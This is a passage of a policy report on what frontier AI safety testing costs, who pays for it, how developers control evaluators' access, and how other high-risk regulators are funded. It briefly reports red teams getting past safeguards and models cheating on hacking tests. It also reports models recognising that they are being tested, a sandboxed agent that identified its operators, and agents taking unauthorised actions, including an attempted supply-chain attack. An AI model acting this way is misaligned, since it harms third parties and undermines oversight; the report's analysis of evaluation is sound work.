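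McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, measured how much models' scores rose when the models could use far more tokens than usual. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12 points. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual limit was already high, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.

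So a bigger allowance can be a waste of money, and an institute may not know that until it has paid for it. The case for paying for a bigger allowance is clearest for hacking tasks. All ten models that UK AISI tested on a set of 71 such tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also found that testers need large allowances to see what recent models can do.

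### Running the agents many times

An AI agent can solve a task once and fail the next time, so testers run each task repeatedly. Computing is the main cost of this step, which is the only step with good published prices.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for about $40,000. The 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens, so the average cost was about $16 per million tokens. The table uses this price to estimate the cost of UK AISI's hacking tests. The costs of single benchmark runs are from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) and *EarlyEval* (2026).

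| What the money buys | Cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | $163 | Published median |
| One agent on eight benchmarks | About $800 | Published median |
| One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, with the most expensive of three models | Over $2,200 | Published |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | Published total |
| Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack, 100 million tokens each | $16,000 | Estimate |
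| 71 hacking tasks, five attempts each, 50 million tokens per attempt | $284,000 | Estimate |

The two estimates probably overstate the number of tokens, because an agent stops when it solves a task. The price could be too high or too low. The strongest models cost more than the average of the nine that Kapoor and Stroebl used, but developers usually charge less for text that an agent rereads at every step, and long runs contain a lot of it.

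Testing costs also vary widely between models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that one task in SWE-bench Verified cost $0.08 with the cheapest combination of model and software and $32 with the most expensive. An institute can't save money by choosing a cheaper model, because it has to test the one the developer is about to release.

### The test of Claude Mythos

UK AISI's best-documented recent test, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is an example of what this computing makes possible. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, The New York Times reported. The test may have taken longer than six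 days, because the institute could have started before the announcement.

Some of the tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

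The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system.

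Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since three successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Halving that range would take about 40 attempts and cost roughly $64,000 instead of $16,000. That is affordable for one test, but less so for every test of every model. For a finding like this one, the extra precision might not be worth the money, because a single complete attack shows that the model is capable of it.

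The simulated network had no defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company. Finding out requires better simulations, and building them takes mostly engineers' time. The need soon became urgent when a newer version of Mythos completed both simulations, and the institute was already building harder ones with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

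### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get a model to do something it should refuse. UK AISI said this gives deeper insight than automated tests but takes more resources, so it usually covers fewer subjects and tries each scenario only once. Most of the cost is labour, although the specialists now use software to send a model thousands of prompts.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's red team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. If four people worked for all six hours, their time would have cost about $3,300 at the institute's top rate.

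The low figure is misleading because it leaves out the years of practice and tool-building that made six hours enough. In February 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for defeating the strongest safeguards, which it can presumably reuse on new models. A successful attack also creates more work, because the developer tries to fix the weakness and someone then has to check the fix. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so it can expect this follow-up work each time.

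### Grading and reporting

Software can grade some tasks, such as whether the model retrieved the hidden text. For open-ended answers, UK AISI uses another AI model with a marking guide written by specialists, and checks that model's marks against human ones. This keeps the computing cost of grading low, but people still have to make sure the scores measure what they appear to measure.

Records of what agents did are often dozens of pages long. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them. Reading each for half an hour would take one person about two years and cost around $435,000, more than the estimated cost of computing for all 71 hacking tasks. Testers therefore have to read a sample or use software to pick out the important parts.

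Skipping this work can lead testers to underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. The review found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a model look less capable than it is. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Unless somebody checks, a model that gets the right answer by a route the testers didn't intend can look more capable than it is.

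The cost of reporting is also mostly staff time. The developer needs enough detail to fix a weakness, while a public report has to leave out anything that would help an attacker. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so staff may have to write up one finding several times.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can answer questions about biology without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. The most direct way to test whether it helps is a trial with human volunteers, and laboratories then become a large part of the cost.

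*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used low-risk materials and resembled parts of the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

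About 5% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, though the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and beginners, but it doesn't settle whether there was a small one.

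The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial was too small. By a standard formula, detecting a rise from 6% to 12% with 80% reliability would take about 280 people in each group, or 560 in all. Researchers would have to pay and supervise 3.7 times as many people in a laboratory.

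Hong and colleagues do not give the trial's cost. Participants were paid by the hour and attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay comes to about $450,000. Ten of the twelve authors worked at Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. If ten staff worked on it for six months to a year at $200,000 a year each, they would have cost another $1 million to $2 million. A guess of $500,000 to $1 million for the laboratory, equipment and materials brings the total to roughly $2 million to $3.5 million.

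The trial was also slow. The researchers published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had released at least seven newer models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls for regular repeats to follow changes in both the models and their users' skills. No institute could run such a trial before every release. It would be more realistic to run one every year or so and check whether cheaper tests give the same answer. The Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders helped pay for this trial, so a public institute could use the evidence without paying for it.

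### A model of the yearly cost

The costs of these steps fit into one formula:

Yearly cost = releases × risk areas × (staff-weeks × weekly cost + computing) + fixed costs

The staff-weeks and computing are for testing one release in one risk area. An institute's fixed costs, which it has even if no model is released, include building new tests, maintaining secure facilities, running laboratory trials and doing research.

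| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 12 | 40 |
| Risk areas | 4 | 6 |
| Staff-weeks per release and area | 6 | 30 |
| Cost of a staff-week | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing per release and area | $16,000 | $300,000 |
| Fixed costs | $10 million | $50 million |
| **Yearly cost** | **$12 million** | **$194 million** |

The low case counts the 12 models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, which OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. Eight of these came out in the last six months of that period. The high case assumes that five developers each release eight models a year, which is the average rate per company over those six months.

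The low case covers essentially the same four risk areas as UK AISI's founding document. The high case splits deliberate misuse into two areas, hacking and chemical or biological weapons, and adds tests of whether models behave as their makers intend.

The staff-weeks are based on three people working for two weeks in the low case and five people working for six weeks in the high case. The durations fit UK AISI's tiers, but the headcounts are assumptions. The weekly cost of $5,000 is UK AISI's top pay and pension divided by 44 working weeks, and the high case doubles it to cover managers, offices and other overheads.

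The low case includes the computing cost of ten attempts at the simulated network attack. The high case adds five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks. Applying that amount to every risk area probably overstates the cost, because few other areas need such long runs.

The fixed costs are the weakest part of the model. The low case assumes 30 staff, one laboratory trial a year at $2 million and a little over $1 million for everything else. The high case assumes 80 staff, two trials a year at $3.5 million each and about $8 million for facilities and research computing.

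In the low case, the tests themselves cost only $2.2 million, or $184,000 per release. Fixed costs make up more than 80% of the total, so an institute that ran half as many tests would save little. In the high case, the tests cost $144 million, or $3.6 million per release, and fixed costs are only about a quarter of the total. Even $3.6 million is only a little over 2% of a $160 million training run.

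The depth of testing affects the cost more than the number of models does. Testing 40 releases a year instead of 12 would raise the low case from $12 million to about $17 million. Testing 12 releases with every other input from the high case would cost $93 million, slightly more than UK AISI's $88 million budget for 2025–26. The American center's $10 million would not quite cover the low case.

### What raises the cost

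Faster releases make testing more expensive and harder to schedule. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, on 23 April, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) on 5 May. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in its series that OpenAI treated as highly capable in both hacking and biology, so a tester could not safely treat it as a minor update. UK AISI's first two tiers could together take two to four weeks, longer than the twelve days between the two reports. An institute therefore needs enough staff for its busiest weeks, and a yearly average doesn't show how many that is.

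Longer tasks need more computing per attempt. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for its easier hacking tasks, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the simulated network attack. At $16 per million tokens, an attempt can cost up to $40, $800 and $1,600 respectively. Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*. Cheaper tokens would offset some of this, but testers also have a reason to buy more tokens when models can work productively for longer.

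Models that recognise a test raise staff costs more than computing costs. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a cheap and obviously artificial test may be worthless. Clues that reveal a test are hard to avoid. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

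Giving an AI agent internet access makes a test more realistic, but the agent can then do real damage. During what the institute called a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since, and said that work remained. Published benchmark prices leave out the engineers' time needed to build secure environments and the extra staff that can be needed to monitor agents while they run.

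### What lowers it

Automation saves the most where testers would otherwise repeat a task many times. UK AISI's optstop, a free program, stops repeating a task once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. *EarlyEval* describes another way to save, by predicting how an agent's attempt will end and stopping it early.

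If optstop cut computing in the high case by 57%, it would save $41 million a year. The real saving would probably be smaller, because UK AISI attempts most of its hard tasks only five times, and the institute acknowledges that the program saves fewer runs when testers have planned fewer. Stopping early is also risky when a model rarely succeeds, since a single success may be the finding that matters. The program therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

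Shared tools make it cheaper to start testing. UK AISI has given away Inspect, its testing software, since April 2024. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, is built on Inspect rather than a new framework. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes also use Inspect, and argue that wider use would significantly lower costs for new testing firms. Inspect also makes it easier for institutes to run each other's tests. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Sharing work this way could save each institute some staff time, though both still need people who understand the results.

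Free access to models may save institutes more than either, and it doesn't appear in any institute's budget. UK AISI and the developers don't publish who pays for the tokens in a pre-deployment test, but the developers probably provide most of them free, since a model that isn't on sale yet may not have a price. Free use of models is already an accepted form of support. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have promised credits to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

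This hidden subsidy would be worth about $770,000 a year in the low case and $72 million in the high case, at customer prices. It costs the developers less, because their prices include a profit margin. Without the subsidy, an institute doing the most thorough tests would have to spend close to UK AISI's entire annual budget, or give agents smaller allowances and risk underestimating their abilities. Public supercomputers would help only with models that anyone can download, because developers normally run their other models on chips they control.

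## Is money what limits public scrutiny of frontier developers?

UK AISI is currently limited more by access than by money. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute, and a larger budget would not have given it access to them. CAISI is also short of money, but it stopped publishing its assessments in a year when its funding hadn't changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, on terms the companies largely set.

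### The case for access, and the reply

A tester with plenty of money still can't examine a model that the developer won't share. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) mainly argues that testers may also see the model too late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version a developer is about to release. By then, a misaligned model in use inside the company could already have run copies of itself without permission or tampered with its successor's training. Apollo's example is the attack this year by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it, however many testers there were.

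Apollo wants to be one of the evaluators inside the companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, and it applies to a public institute as much as to a nonprofit.

The counterargument is that access is of little use without people who know what to look for. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to review a risk report's section on AI automating research and development. The reviewers found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was too small and too vaguely worded to support much, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". They agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A less expert reader could have missed all of this in the same documents. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also thinks that expertise and repeatable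 tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A rough estimate suggests that if every developer gave government staff access, UK AISI could afford to send people in, but CAISI would need more money first. Placing six people inside each of five developers would take 30 staff. At UK AISI's top rate of pay and pension, they would cost $6.7 million a year, or about 8% of its planned budget for 2026–27. At the average cost NIST has planned for new staff, they would cost CAISI $6.1 million a year, more than 60% of its budget, and the center may not have 30 employees in total.

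Money and access also affect each other. Developers cooperate with UK AISI partly because its staff find flaws that the companies can fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. An institute that couldn't afford such staff would have less to offer developers in return for early access.

### Testing by consent

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. It therefore also has no right to find out how a developer trained a model, and has to rely on what the developer chooses to tell it.

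The government has shown little interest in changing this. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by the existing expert regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The answer didn't mention powers for the institute. Regulation at the point of use suits a medical or financial product reasonably well, but it does much less about a model that a company is still training or using only internally.

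Testing in the United States is voluntary too. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in the autumn to lead on AI, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump's task force nevertheless said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused.

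### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and added, "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

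Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the lack of access.

The restriction ended informally, as it had begun. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The usual figure of 17 days is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company was already holding back Mythos 5.1 when Politico's story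 appeared.

UK AISI's planned budget for 17 days is about £2.8 million ($3.7 million). In that time, its staff could still do research and test models that were already on sale, but the institute could not have spent any of the money on access to Mythos 5.1, even as an ordinary customer.

Legal powers might not have helped much. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies that wanted British customers a strong reason to comply. It would be much harder to make an American company hand over a model it wasn't offering in Britain, against the wishes of its own government. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so it was evidently prepared to go further than a request. A British law would be more useful against a developer that was itself unwilling to cooperate.

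### CAISSI's directors, reporting lines and silence

The American center's trouble has been with its own leadership rather than with a foreign government. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reported. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the center's acting director. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by November.

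It is also unclear who oversees the director. Around April, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, according to a press account relayed by Reuters. Cairncross's office later asked developers to withhold models from Britain. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the center report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

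The center had stopped publishing assessments by August, when members of Congress began asking why. It had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI as recently as July. DualChem came out in October, but Scale AI published it.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because an office that works for the president might get better access to models and a larger budget but publish less of what it finds.

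### How much of the difference is budget?

UK AISI has about eight times CAISSI's budget, but that difference alone doesn't seem to explain why UK AISI has continued to publish while CAISSI has stopped. With an eighth of the budget, CAISSI would be expected to publish perhaps an eighth as much, or somewhat more if it concentrated on a few models.

NIST estimated that the extra $16 million it requested would double the center's output of reports in 2027, and that the existing budget was enough for one every three months. The center stopped publishing within a single fiscal year, on the same appropriation, so something other than that year's budget must have changed.

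The center's formal mandate probably doesn't explain the missing reports, because its listed duties have hardly changed since June 2025. Leadership and political direction fit the timing better. Fall left in July, and by August Congress was asking about the reports. But no public evidence shows that anyone ordered the center to stop publishing, and a small organisation that had lost its director and some of its specialists might have struggled to finish reports anyway. Higher pay might have kept some of them, so money could still have contributed indirectly.

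Being close to the head of government doesn't seem enough to silence an institute. UK AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026, and in October it was still publishing about its own security failures. One difference is that Ian Hogarth still chairs the institute he co-founded. Another may be that Britain mostly tests other countries' companies. A critical report on an American model is less awkward for a British minister than for an American official.

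The two cases can't show how much of the outcome was due to budget and how much to politics, because the institutes differ in money, staff, leadership, host department and relationship to the industry all at once. Political backing also brings money. The Treasury announced £120 million more for UK AISI in the same month that the institute regained early access, and ministers' interest in the institute probably contributed to both. Neither country has had a well-funded institute without political support, or a poorly funded one with plenty of it.

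Published work is also an imperfect measure. CAISI still has a role in the administration's testing of models before deployment, and it may be giving officials and developers detailed findings that it doesn't publish. Those findings could make the models safer, but Congress, other governments and the public couldn't check whether they had.

The 2027 budget may provide a clearer test. If Congress grants the $27 million and the center still publishes no reports, lack of money will seem a poor explanation. If reports resume, the cause will be harder to identify, because a new director could arrive at the same time.

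### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers offer another route to scrutiny that doesn't depend on either government. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes, the team has six people, with company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic has no veto. But Anthropic can remove information.

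The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

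Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust its judgement on the evidence they can't see. This is a handicap, because METR itself thought that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report still prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build more powerful ones, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

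OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that examines models' internal workings. The table gives the main terms for the three evaluators whose arrangements are best documented.

| Evaluator and developer | Size and length | What the developer can keep out of reports | Who pays |
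|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Any non-public information | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | No fee to Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing |

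OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication, and the programme's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", which can delay a report. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

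Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, because outsiders know least about these models and Apollo's argument about timing mostly concerns them.

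METR's work at OpenAI looks more probing. It will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees from raising concerns quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships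 over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls well short of what Altman promised.

### Who pays the evaluators?

The private route doesn't lack money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which is two and a half times UK AISI's planned annual budget and twenty times CAISSI's.

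Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic itself has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it could probably withstand losing Anthropic as a client, but a small evaluator in the same position might hesitate to publish harsh findings.

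Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it examines, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged the ties, and it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. An accountant with similar connections might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's blunt review in May is some evidence that these ties haven't made it timid, but one review can't show how it would act if Anthropic threatened to end its access.

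UK AISI has the same weakness, since developers can stop sharing models with it whenever they like, but its income is safer. Public money, or a compulsory levy on developers distributed by a public body, would give private evaluators similar financial protection. At UK AISI's top rate, the staff time for Apollo's four-month pilot would cost only about $444,000, so governments could fund much of this work without large budgets. They would still need a law requiring developers to maintain evaluators' access after an unwelcome report.

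## How are inspectors of other high-risk industries staffed and paid for?

Unlike AI safety institutes, the American regulators of nuclear plants, drugs, banks and aircraft have legal powers over the companies they oversee. Each of the four spends about $1 billion to $1.8 billion a year on this work and employs about 2,800 to 7,500 people. Three of them get most of the money from the companies they oversee. UK AISI has about as many staff per company it follows as some of these regulators, but far fewer per product.

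### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Congress gave it $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, enough for the equivalent of 2,802 full-time staff, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. Fees on licence holders cover $818.9 million of that, or 84%.

About half the agency's staff, 1,380 people, work on operating reactors. The agency expects to oversee 95 power reactors in 2027, along with 29 smaller facilities such as research reactors. That works out to 14 or 15 staff and $4.3 million per power reactor. These staff include managers, researchers and the engineers who review licence changes; 485 of them do oversight, or about five per power reactor.

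Some of the five are resident inspectors, who work at the plant every day. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. Each plant has at least two, and the NRC had about 150 in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. To keep them independent, the NRC limits them to seven years at any one plant, discourages them from socialising with plant employees, and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors.

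The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges by the hour for specific services, such as reviewing an application, and adds an annual fee to cover most of its other costs. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) put the expected income at $189.4 million from services and $630.3 million from annual fees. The final rates were $337 an hour for services and $5.55 million a year for each operating reactor, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

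Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and the agency then collects enough in fees to repay most of it. Taxpayers cover the remaining $153 million, which pays for work such as preparing rules for new reactor designs.

Congress can therefore cut the NRC's budget even though this saves taxpayers little. The 2027 request would cut the budget by 8% and staff by 7%. Reactor oversight would lose 40 full-time posts, a reduction the NRC attributes to simpler inspections under a 2024 law.

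### Drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Its drug review cost $1.76 billion in fiscal 2025 and took 5,153 full-time staff, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Drug companies' fees paid for 77% of the cost.

A drug company pays the FDA once when it applies and then every year for each approved product. The FDA works out the total it needs, then sets the fees to raise 20% from applications and 80% from the annual charges. The fees paid averaged about $4.3 million for a full application and $404,000 a year for a product. Makers of drugs for rare diseases and small companies with a first drug can often avoid the application fee.

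The FDA received the equivalent of 119 full applications in 2025, counting an application without clinical data as half. That is 43 staff and $14.7 million per application. Both figures overstate the resources used on a typical application, because the same staff also oversee clinical trials, review changes to approved drugs and write guidance.

Congress introduced prescription drug user fees in 1992. In return for the fees, the FDA commits to targets for its reviews, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current authorization runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its commitments with industry trade groups and then sends the agreement to Congress, according to AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*.

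### Banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks that hold about two thirds of American banking assets. It spent $1.30 billion in fiscal 2025 and gets no money from Congress. About 94% of its income comes from assessments, which banks pay twice a year, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

The agency had 3,138 employees at the end of that year, and 66% of them were examiners, according to its annual report, reproduced in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026). That is about two examiners for each of its 1,010 institutions. The average is not very informative because the institutions vary widely in size. 695 of them have less than $1 billion in assets, and 54 have more than $10 billion.

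In 2023 the OCC assigned 31% of its examiners to large banks, according to ICBA's *OCC* (2023), a news item from a community bankers' association. If that share still held in 2025, about 640 examiners worked on large banks. That would be an average of 12 for each of the 54 banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The very largest banks probably have many more, because other teams cover the midsize ones.

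The OCC keeps examiners on site continuously at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets and at those with a foreign parent, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. A team of foreign supervisors that reviewed the agency in 2013 concluded that it should pull resident examiners out of the largest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*. The OCC then planned to station fewer examiners at big banks and move its top experts to reviews of risks across the industry, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*. An examiner who compares several banks can spot an outlier that looks normal to a colleague who sees only one.

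### What fees do to a regulator

Fees put the cost of oversight on the companies that make it necessary, and the regulator's income can grow with its workload. The danger is regulatory capture, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes as a regulator acting in the industry's interest instead of the public's.

The FDA's rules make it difficult for a company to buy a favourable decision outright. A company owes the application fee when it submits the application, whatever the FDA later decides. The agency also pools the money, so no reviewer's salary depends on a particular applicant. Approving more drugs wouldn't raise the FDA's income much either, because it sets the fees to reach a fixed total.

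The industry as a whole has more influence. At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA's drug review had enough available fee money in reserve for about 11.5 weeks. If Congress let the fee law lapse, the agency would soon have to lay people off, so it has a strong reason to reach an agreement with the trade groups. The review targets add pressure, because a reviewer who wants another month to settle a doubt may have to choose between missing a target and deciding on the available evidence. But the targets also serve patients, who suffer when a good drug arrives late.

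The law limits this dependence by requiring a minimum of public money, so Congress cannot use the fees to replace public funding altogether. In 2025, the FDA could use the fees only if it also spent at least $288 million from its ordinary appropriations on drug review, and it spent $399 million.

The OCC has a different problem, because American banks can choose between a national charter, which puts them under the OCC, and a state charter. In fiscal 2025 the agency approved nine conversions to national charters, each adding a bank that pays it assessments. This gives the agency a reason to keep its charges low and its supervision tolerable.

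In September 2025 the OCC cut its main assessment rates by 30% for banks with up to $40 billion in assets and 22% for larger ones. It expects to employ the equivalent of 2,767 full-time staff in fiscal 2026, a fifth fewer than the year before. The agency attributes the lower rates to greater efficiency. It had $1.76 billion unspent, more than a year's costs, so it wasn't short of money. A secure income lets a regulator keep its examiners, but its leaders can still choose to have fewer.

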